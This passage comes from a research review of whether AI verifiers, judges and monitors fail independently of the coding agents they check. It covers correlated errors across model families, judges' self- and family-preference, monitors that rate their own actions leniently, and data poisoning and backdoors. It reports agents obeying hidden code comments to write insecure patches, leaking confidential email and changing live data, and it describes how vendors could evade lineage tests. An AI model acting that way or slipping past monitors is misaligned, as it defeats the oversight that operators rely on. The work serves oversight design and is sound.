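A high p-value is therefore more reassuring the more often the test detects real relationships. Suppose 10% of the pairs an auditor examines share a lineage, and the test detects 88% of these with a false-alarm rate of 1%, as Stemma did. If the test flags a pair, the chance that the two are related rises from 10% to 91%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 1.3%, which may be good enough when an honest vendor has lost track of a model's origin.

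If the vendors of related models know how to evade the test, so that it flags their models no more often than unrelated ones, the chance that an unflagged pair is related remains 10%, the same as before the test. An auditor who suspects a vendor of hiding something therefore learns nothing from the absence of a match.

Lineage tests are therefore better for rejecting a verifier than for approving one. To show that a model has its own lineage, a vendor would have to open its training records, including the random starting weights, the copies of the model saved during training and the sources of the training data. If the vendor can't or won't do this, Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule applies, under which a model of unknown lineage doesn't count as independent.

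## How far different model families make different mistakes

If a vendor opens its training records and proves that its reviewer model shares no ancestor with a client's coding agent, how much joint failure this prevents depends on how often unrelated models fail on the same items. Several studies have measured this by comparing models from different families, which are groups of models from one developer, such as Meta's Llama models, that usually share a design and often an ancestor. The studies sort models by brand and public documentation and don't test lineage, so a few of their "different" families may be related.

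### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It uses records from two public leaderboards. Helm's records cover 71 models on 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's cover 349 models on 12,032.

When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would produce a match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

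This measure is narrower than joint failure because it covers only questions that both models get wrong. It matters when a verifier works out its own answer and compares it with the system's. If both are wrong but their answers differ, the comparison still reveals a problem. On Helm, a pair of models gives the same wrong answer to an average of 60% of the questions both get wrong, and the comparison would miss those errors.

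To see which pairs match most often, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts each pair's matching rate from facts about the two models. For Helm, the predicted rate in percent is

60.2 + 2.2 (if the models come from the same company) + 5.5a₁ + 5.4a₂ + 2.6a₁a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies, in standard deviations above or below the average model. The last term means that the rate is especially high when both models are accurate. The formula gives these predictions:

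| Pair of models on Helm | Predicted matching rate |
|---|---|
| Different companies, both one standard deviation below average accuracy | 51.9% |
| Different companies, both average | 60.2% |
| Same company, both average | 62.4% |
| Different companies, both one standard deviation above average | 73.7% |

A customer who insists on a different company therefore gains about two points on Helm, and could lose far more by choosing two very accurate models. Family matters more on Hugging Face, perhaps because many models on that leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of the same few open models. Sharing a company adds 6.6 points there and sharing a base architecture adds another 7.6, while raising both models' accuracy from average to one standard deviation above average adds only 5.0.

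The regression doesn't show that accuracy causes models to agree. Accurate models mainly get hard questions wrong, and a hard question may have one especially plausible wrong option. Its listed answer may also be wrong, in which case two models that both choose the right answer will count as sharing an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike, although some are closer to the truth than others.

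Some pairs of models from different companies also make very similar mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. A rule requiring a system and its verifier to come from different companies would accept this pair.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They then simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When the employers used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.3%. Every employer was presumably right to reject some of the applicants who got no interview, so not all of the difference is due to mistakes.

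These models are now old. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT models with three more recent Claude models in an exploratory check. The GPT models and the two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Ding's main experiment shows that asking one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking a second model. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

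### What more families add to a panel

Kohli's nine judges, worth only 2.18 effective votes, came from seven families, with two judges from OpenAI and two from Meta. Errors in these two same-family pairs had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for the 34 pairs from different families. Two pairs are too few to say much about families in general, but in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

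Kohli also tried keeping only the best judge from each family. The seven remaining judges amounted to 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the original nine judges had. The two he dropped were the weaker models from OpenAI and Meta, and the better models tended to fail on the same items. This fits the Helm result, where accurate models matched each other most often.

The main weakness of Kohli's study is its choice of items. They come from a collection made for studying human disagreement, and at least 80% of the human annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 main items. On many of the others, a judge's answer that counts as wrong may be a reasonable minority view.

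Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. On the 179 clearer items, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On a separate test with fixed right answers, where the majority was right 93% of the time, it had 1.99. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would have 5.8 effective votes on the main items, although this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

A unanimous verdict from this panel is therefore weaker evidence than one from nine independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the main items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel's majority vote was also little better than its best judge, at 72.0% correct compared with 71.8%. On a second set of items, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%.

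Chen found a similarly small family effect in 15 newer models from nine companies. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families on a mixture of subjects, and 0.40 and 0.38 on one harder test. When models were equally good, a panel of different models beat repeated runs of one model. But combining models rarely beat the single best model unless something in the question indicated which model to trust.

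Multiple-choice tests may also make panels look better than they are, because one model's lucky guess prevents a failure by the whole panel. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without the answer options, all the models he tested failed on the same 12.7% of them.

### Forty-eight attempts at one program

Writing a program leaves far more room for different mistakes than choosing from a few options. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program takes radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

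Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time, and six never failed in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. Every shared fault in the first analysis affected programs from both universities. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees.

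Knight and Leveson warn that their result comes from one small program and may not apply to others. Most of their programmers also had less than a year of professional experience. However, the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programmers' versions.

To repeat the experiment with AI, Ron and colleagues used 23 models in five coding tools and asked for the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of entry test, and 27 of those never failed in a million tests.

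The programs had 429 joint failures, 3.7 times the 115 that independence predicts, compared with a tenfold excess for the students. One very poor program lowers the programs' ratio. It failed on 10,469 inputs, so chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. The 17 programs written in Rust, which don't include that program, had 419 joint failures, when independence predicts about five.

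Ron and colleagues also compared the 210 pairs among the 21 programs that failed at least once, since the correlation between two programs' failures is undefined if either never failed. Of the 52 pairs written with the same tool, 34 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Of the 158 pairs written with different tools, 87 (55%) did. Most of the tools ran only their own developer's models, so a different tool usually meant a different model family. The comparison excludes OpenAI's Codex because no program written with it ever failed.

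The 10-point difference is weak evidence about tools because the pairs overlap heavily. The 121 identical pairs can only be the 120 pairs within one group of 16 programs that all failed on the same inputs, plus one other pair. Most of the comparison therefore depends on which programs happened to share a single mistake.

### The smallest-circle mistake

Three of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Checking this requires finding the smallest circle that contains all three points. For two of these conditions, many of the AI-written programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

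The two circles are the same for an equilateral triangle, but they differ when a triangle has an angle wider than 90 degrees. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 centred at (5, 0) contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake finds that they don't.

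The mistake affects only 419 inputs in a million, so a program that contains it has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. It also appears in programs from several tools and in all three languages, since changing the language doesn't correct a programmer's misunderstanding of which circle to use.

The published counts fit 18 of the 48 programs containing this mistake: the group of 16, plus two that also fail on other inputs. This explains why a majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131:

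| Source of failures | Average for one program | Average for a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest-circle mistake | 157 | 131 |
| Everything else | 230 | Almost none |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Most of the other failures came from the one very poor program, which the other two programs in a vote almost always outvote. The smallest-circle mistake survives a vote when at least two of the three programs contain it, which happens in 31% of possible groups of three. Of the individual programs, 37.5% contain it. Voting therefore removed nearly all the one-off failures but only a sixth of the shared ones. If more than half the programs had contained the mistake, voting would have made it more common.

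A project can do better by investigating every disagreement between the programs. The mistake then goes unnoticed only if all three programs contain it, which is true of about 5% of groups. With just two programs, a system and its verifier, the verifier would also have the mistake in 36% of the cases where the system has it. Comparing the two would expose the mistake in the other 64%, as long as someone investigates each disagreement.

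### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

One specification can't show how common such shared mistakes are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then took majority votes among the rest.

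The reported figure is the share of the possible gain that voting achieved. Suppose a typical program is fully correct 88% of the time, and a vote among independent programs would be correct 95% of the time. If the actual vote is correct 91% of the time, it has achieved three of the seven available percentage points, or 0.43. A value of 1 means voting worked as well as it would have under independence, and 0 means it added nothing.

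| Programs in the vote | From one model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Five | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Across all votes of three, the figure was 0.43. Using different models helped more than using different programming languages (0.44, against 0.37 for a single language). Changing the prompt, for instance by asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

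The actual improvement from voting was small. Single programs were fully correct 88% of the time on average, compared with 90% for votes of three and 91% for votes of five. The best combination of two models reached 97%, while one of them, GPT-OSS, reached 98% by itself. A project that could identify its best model in advance would have done better using that model alone.

The choice of models also mattered a good deal. Votes of five that combined GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. With two weaker models, Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, voting did worse than the average single program.

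The estimate for independent programs assumes that a program is as likely to fail one test as another. Some tests are harder than others, so part of the shortfall comes from difficulty that would affect any group of programmers. Nogueira and colleagues also left out problems that most models solved or most failed, and they didn't test the largest models. The figure for mixed models may understate the benefit of using three different models, because a group of three counts as mixed even if two of its programs come from the same model.

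Counting failures on the same inputs can miss shared mistakes. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but when Nogueira and colleagues read the code, they found that most of the programs had the same flaw. These programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged in it.

### Why a lower correlation can make little difference

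Gorbett and colleagues measured how pairing verifiers from different model families affects the errors that both accept. They had 15 open models from five families judge true and false claims from five datasets. For the family comparison, they used simple classifiers called probes, which use a model's internal values rather than its written answers to predict whether a claim is true. The results may therefore differ for a verifier that reasons in text before answering.

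With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and the share of false claims that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Using models from different families only slightly reduces how often both accept the same false claim. If each model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims, independent models would both accept 1%. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors adds 0.36 × 10% × 90%, for a total of 4.2%. Changing families lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the total to 3.3%, which is still more than three times the rate for independent models.

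A small difference in accuracy can outweigh the advantage of using a verifier from another family. In the example, a verifier from the same family would do as well as the one from another family if it wrongly accepted 6.6% of false claims instead of 10%. The verifier from another family would be the worse choice if it wrongly accepted more than about 15%.

That kind of difference affected the study. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the correlation was still lower between families than within them, but the gap was smaller (0.30 versus 0.36 with the first type of probe). The share of false claims that both models accepted was about one percentage point lower between families with that type of probe, and no lower with the other. Among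 models of similar size, they found no statistically clear difference in correlation, though few pairs remained.

Individual pairs differed far more than families did. The share of false claims that both probes accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair and the dataset.

### Is a different family worth having?

Models from different families made less similar errors on average than models from the same family, or gained more from voting, in every study that compared them, at least before corrections for accuracy and size. But they were still far from independent. The table shows how much of the gap to independence each change closed. The figures for Kim and colleagues are their regression's predictions for models of average accuracy.

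| Measure | Same family | Different families | If independent | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option on Helm (Kim and colleagues) | 62% | 60% | 33% | 8% |
| Same wrong option on Hugging Face, by company and architecture (Kim and colleagues) | 54% | 40% | 13% | 34% |
| Error correlation of nine judges (Kohli) | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0 | 11% |
| Error correlation on mixed subjects (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0 | 13% |
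| Pairs of programs that fail identically, by coding tool (Ron and colleagues) | 65% | 55% | About 0% | 16% |
| Share of possible voting gain, by model (Nogueira and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.44 | 1 | 23% |
| Error correlation of probes (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0 | 28% |

The measures are too different to average, but none of the changes covered much more than a third of the distance. If two verifiers are equally accurate and cost the same, the one from another family is the better choice. But the fact that two models come from different companies doesn't justify multiplying their error rates to get a joint failure rate.

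How much diversity can help depends on why unrelated models make the same mistakes. If the cause is similar training, a developer could in principle train a much more independent verifier by training it differently. If the items themselves are misleading, even a verifier with a completely separate history may fail on them. The students at two universities also made related geometric mistakes in their programs, which suggests that misleading items are at least part of the cause. Kohli's estimate for human annotators suggests that language models also share some other source of error.

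Model family is a weak guide to how similar any particular pair's errors will be. On Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made more similar errors than either same-family pair, while GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash complemented each other unusually well. A project that can assemble a few hundred test items with known answers will learn more from testing its own pair on them than from knowing which vendors made the models.

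Most of these studies also gave two models the same task and compared the results. A code reviewer instead reads the coding agent's finished patch, and may accept a wrong solution that it would never have written itself. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

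## Judges and monitors that share a model or context with what they check

A verifier that reviews another system's finished work can accept an error because of which model produced it. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere, and some judges also favour output from other models in their family. Such a judge might catch a bug in an unrelated model's patch but accept the same bug in a patch from a model in its own family.

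Researchers have proposed three reasons why a model may overrate its own writing. It may recognise the writing as its own and give it extra credit. It may give higher scores to text it finds easy to predict, which includes text like its own. Or it may have learned the same error as the model that wrote the answer, and so mark a wrong answer as correct. Rewording the text might remove the first two effects, but it would not correct a shared error.

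### Separating favouritism from good judgement

A judge that prefers its own answers may be correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to find out how often this happens. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference was justified because their answers were better. Judges favoured their own wrong answers mainly on questions they were bad at, and did so less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

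A judge that can't solve a question may vote erratically and sometimes pick its own answer by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by comparing a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. With this control, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

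Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, looked for favouritism within families. Judges from four open model families chose between pairs of answers to 194 prompts, and no judge rated its own answers. The obvious measure is how much more support a judge gives its own family than the others. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 percentage points and the Yi judge had none. But Qwen had the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, so even a fair judge would have favoured Qwen. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and compared the judges:

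| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family got more support from its own judge, by 6.7 points on average. The judges also changed their verdict in 55% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues counted these comparisons as ties, which may hide some of the judges' preference for their own family.

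Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't stop judges from favoring answers from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight unlabelled answers to medical questions. Judges placed their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. One of the two usually came from the judge itself, so the result doesn't separate family preference from self-preference.

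The evidence conflicts on why judges favour text from their own model or family. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave tokens in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other text. Accounting for this predictability shrank the same-family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove predictability causes it. But in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own output when the comparison included only text they found very predictable. The preference was much clearer when the judge recognised the text as its own.

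### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Some leaderboards try to avoid self-preference by leaving the judge out of the ranking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges also favour other models that behave like them. Their measure of similarity is chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

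Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than expected, and 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each question has four options. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time. They would both be wrong 4% of the time, and a third of those times they would choose the same wrong option, which adds 1.3%. Expected agreement is therefore 65.3%. Now suppose the models are actually both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10. CAPA then depends on how often their wrong answers match:

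| Questions with the same wrong answer | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 70% | 0.13 |
| 6 of 10 | 76% | 0.31 |
| 10 of 10 | 80% | 0.42 |

The error correlation phi is 0.38 in all three cases because it depends only on whether each answer was wrong. CAPA can also use the probabilities the models assign to each option. When it does, two models that are both almost undecided between A and B count as similar, even if one leans towards A and the other towards B.

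In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that on one benchmark a chance-corrected measure of agreement was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement.

Goel and colleagues used nine open models from 2024 as judges, drawn from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families. Without an answer key, the judges marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge.

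Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after correction for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model was right less often on the multiple-choice version (41% against 51%). After the correction, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was generally weaker for the larger judges.

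Shared errors could explain these results even if judges had no preference for familiar writing. Without an answer key, a judge accepts answers that match its own. If it makes the same mistake as the model it is marking, both the pair's CAPA and the model's mark rise. An answer key would expose the mistake, but changing the writing style would not.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues also found. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty explains little of the trend, which was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. If the trend continues, it will get harder to find a capable verifier that makes different mistakes from the model it checks.

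### The same action in a different context

A model's context is everything it receives as input, including the conversation so far. Coding agents often review their own work in the conversation in which they produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, a paper from March, tested whether this makes them more lenient. They kept the action the same and presented it to the monitor in three ways:

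- In a new conversation, where the user's message contains the action and asks for a rating.
- As the model's own previous turn, after which the user asks for a rating.
- In a single response, where the model produces the action and then rates it.

The action is identical in each case, so its quality and style can't explain a difference in ratings. The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

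In one experiment, the models wrote patches for real software bugs, and the projects' tests showed which patches worked. When the models rated patches in a new conversation, the ratings had an AUC of 0.99, meaning that a working patch almost always scored higher than a failing one. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same response. GPT-5's ratings of its own patches rose most for those that failed.

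In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues hid comments in the code that told the agent to write something insecure, and kept the patches in which the agent obeyed. In one setting, the monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the monitor's own work. The largest changes came in a simulated office, where an agent could leak confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Large shifts towards harsher ratings also occurred, but were five to ten times rarer.

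Simply telling a monitor that it had written the patch usually changed its score by less than half a point out of 10. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that such labels changed the scores of identical text. A cautious project would remove both the label and the conversation from what the monitor sees.

The bias was strongest when a model rated work it had produced itself, and often disappeared when researchers inserted another model's work as its previous turn. Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUC of 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches this way. A monitor may therefore do well when a developer tests it on a fixed set of examples, but do worse when it checks its own work. Allowing more reasoning didn't reliably help. The experiments were short and simple, so the size of the effect in long working sessions is unknown.

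### A fresh context as a separate test

Opening a new conversation avoids this bias without changing the model, and a program can check that this was done. The software that calls the verifier assembles the verifier's input, so it can record that input exactly, and an auditor can search the record for the agent's messages. The agent must not control this software, or it could write its own account of the work into the verifier's instructions. A fresh context takes a little more computation than a follow-up question, because the system can't reuse its processing of the earlier conversation.

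Passing this test shows only what the verifier didn't read, so a second copy of the agent's own model can pass it. A model from another company can pass a lineage test but still adopt the agent's misreading if it sees the whole conversation. Projects therefore need to check context and lineage separately.

Evidence that a fresh context helps a model find errors is mixed. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, clearly better than the 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not statistically significantly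 different from the fresh-session score.

Song's first version also reported a clear advantage over a single review. He later excluded one run because he couldn't confirm that its records were unedited model output, and the advantage disappeared. The planted errors may also understate the benefit, since the model didn't make them and Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient towards their own work.

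### What the verifier should not read

Sion and April propose withholding the coding agent's conversation, reasoning and tests from the verifier, because each can pass on the agent's interpretation of the task. Their verifier first writes tests from the specification, without seeing the code. After the project freezes those tests, the verifier reads the code and adds more.

One of their test services handled payments. It attached a key to each request so that a retried payment wouldn't go through twice, and the specification tied that key to the user, not the login session. The agent's program did this correctly, but its tests never checked it. Sion and April planted one fault that tied the key to the session and a similar one in the code for paging through results. Over five runs, the agent's tests missed both faults every time, while the fresh verifier caught them in 6 of 10 cases. A verifier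 that relied on the agent's tests could easily have missed them too.

Reading the code did not make the verifier worse at finding faults. Tests written from the specification alone caught 90.6% of the planted faults, and tests by a verifier that saw the code from the start caught 93.7%. Starting from the specification did help the verifier notice some points that Sion and April had deliberately left ambiguous. The agent and the verifier that saw the code from the start never raised these points, and neither did the other provider's model, even when it started from the specification.

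The verifier still needs the specification. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, the small reviewer that saw only the patch accepted all nine patches that left out required behaviour. A project should give the verifier the task in its original words and withhold the agent's account of it.

Claude Code's action classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and the results of its commands, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. But the classifier also loses any useful information in the removed material.

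### Monitors from the same provider

Even if a monitor has a fresh context, someone still has to choose which model to use. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared 16 models as monitors in *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026). It inserted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions into real coding sessions, producing 2,904 test cases. Each monitor rated the severity of the failure from 1 to 10, and Apollo compared the rating with a reference score.

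The monitors' errors were correlated within some model families. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and was 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. By the formula for effective votes, two monitors with a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent monitors.

In one case, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process, which changed live data. The reference severity was 8. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 both rated it 5, so their average is 5. GPT-5.5 rated it 7, so its average with Opus 4.8 is 6.

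Averaging different models consistently beat running one model several times. Averaging repeated runs evens out a model's random variation, but it can't correct a tendency to be too lenient or too severe. The gains over the best single monitor were small. Opus 4.8's ratings alone had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. Adding GPT-5.5 raised the correlation to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro as well raised it to 0.92. Apollo chose these combinations after seeing the results, so even these gains may be overstated. Combining models can also save money, because two cheap models often beat one expensive model. The cheap pair Apollo recommends costs about 4 cents per session, compared with 42 cents for Opus 4.8.

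The reference scores came from a more elaborate process that also used language models. Apollo's staff agreed with 99 of the 100 scores they checked by hand, but a mistake made by both that process and the monitors would not show up as an error. The study also didn't test whether monitors are more lenient towards agents built on their own model.

### Judges that showed no favouritism

Some panels show no sign of family preference. *DistressBench* (October 2026), a study of how well models support people in crisis, used three judges. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first, and the most lenient judge was also a Meta model, which suggested possible family preference. The researchers rescored eleven models, each without the judge from its own family. Removing a judge lowers all scores, because both remaining judges must agree to form a majority. After allowing for that, the researchers found that no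 model had gained materially from its own family's judge, and Muse Spark stayed first.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found no advantage for a related judge. Judges had to pick the true description of a conversation from a set that included false ones, using only an explanation of a model's internal activity. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the descriptions. A larger Qwen model scored 0.605, slightly below the 0.615 of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model. A judge with the same weights as Qwen2.5-7B also did no better than DeepSeek.

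This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Qwen2.5-7B wrote both the true and the false descriptions. A bias towards Qwen's writing would have applied to all of them, so it would not have helped the judge choose. Detecting favouritism requires the judge to choose between related and unrelated work, as in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues.

### When a related judge is the better choice

The average preference in Awuni and colleagues' study was small enough that a difference in skill could outweigh it. The share of a system's errors that a verifier misses is its general miss rate multiplied by R, the coincident-failure ratio. For example, a strong related reviewer that misses 10% of errors in general and has an R of 2 with the coding agent would miss 20% of the agent's errors. A weaker, unrelated reviewer with a general miss rate of 25% and an R of 1.2 would miss 30%. The related reviewer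 is the better choice unless its R is above 3.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking with a model from another family often helped more than self-checking, which gained little. But models that solved problems better were generally also better at verifying solutions. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused his 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 to compare reviewers. GPT-5.4 did not do significantly better than a fresh session of Claude, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude.

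Human reviewers share no weights with the model they check, but they can still be much worse than an automated classifier at catching its errors. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Claude Code's own classifier caught 89%. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working on an artificial project and didn't know the study was measuring their approvals. The researchers also inserted the dangerous commands, so the test doesn't show how the classifier treats dangerous ones that Claude chose.

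A project that can run two reviews can use both a related and an unrelated model. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, a model from another developer, together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of its advantage over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

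## Separate training data and traits passed on through model-written text

Even when a coding agent and its reviewer come from different developers and share no ancestor model, they have usually learned from much of the same text, which can make both fail on the same patch. If hundreds of web pages repeat the same bad advice about an encryption library, the agent may follow it and the reviewer may miss the mistake.

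An attacker might also deliberately publish pages that teach models to treat an insecure function as safe, or to behave differently whenever a rare phrase appears (a backdoor). If the system and its verifier both train on those pages, one attack compromises both. The attack may not need many pages. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites research by Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows.

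Developers also use models to write training examples, filter web pages and rank answers. As in distillation, a reviewer fine-tuned on the coding agent's text may pick up some of the agent's tendencies, even ones not mentioned in the text.

Leading models cannot have completely separate training data. Each learns from trillions of tokens, and only the public web supplies that much text. Developers filter the web text differently and add books, code and licensed archives, but they all still rely on the web. The web also contains a lot of model-written text, so a vendor can unintentionally train on a rival's output. Since forbidding any overlap would rule out nearly every pair of models, a realistic rule would require less, such as separate fine-tuning data or proof that neither model trained on some particular material.

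### What a developer can show about its dataset

The easiest check is to read what the developer has published. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. But Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a developer can falsify the data it reports. Even an accurate summary that lists a web crawl doesn't show whether the crawl included a planted page.

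A cryptographic commitment prevents the developer from later changing which documents it claims to have trained on. Before training, the developer hashes every document, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, which it publishes. It can then prove that a document is in the dataset by revealing about 30 hashes, even if there are a billion documents. If it sorted the documents by hash first, it can also prove that a document is not in the dataset by revealing the two neighbours it would lie between.

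This proof of absence covers only exact copies, because changing one comma gives a document a new hash. A commitment also doesn't show that the developer trained the model on the committed dataset, or that it used nothing else.

### Linking the data to the finished model

In proof of learning, an earlier idea, a developer saves copies of the weights during training (checkpoints), and an auditor repeats some of the steps between them. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if a developer can forge a second record that leads to the same final weights through different data, the two records contradict each other about whether the model trained on certain examples.

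Choi and colleagues designed a protocol that makes such forgeries much harder:

1. The developer computes a hash of the whole dataset and uses it to generate the model's random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single bit of the data changes both, so the developer can't pick a convenient starting point or rearrange the data afterwards.
2. The developer trains the model, saving checkpoints, and gives the auditor the data, code and checkpoints.
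3. The auditor checks how well each checkpoint predicts the examples that came just before it. Because models retain recent examples best, invented checkpoints and skipped examples stand out.
4. The auditor retrains a few stretches, chosen at random or because they look suspicious, and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, plus whatever any retraining requires. Choi and colleagues tried them on a 124-million-parameter model and on public models with up to a billion parameters.

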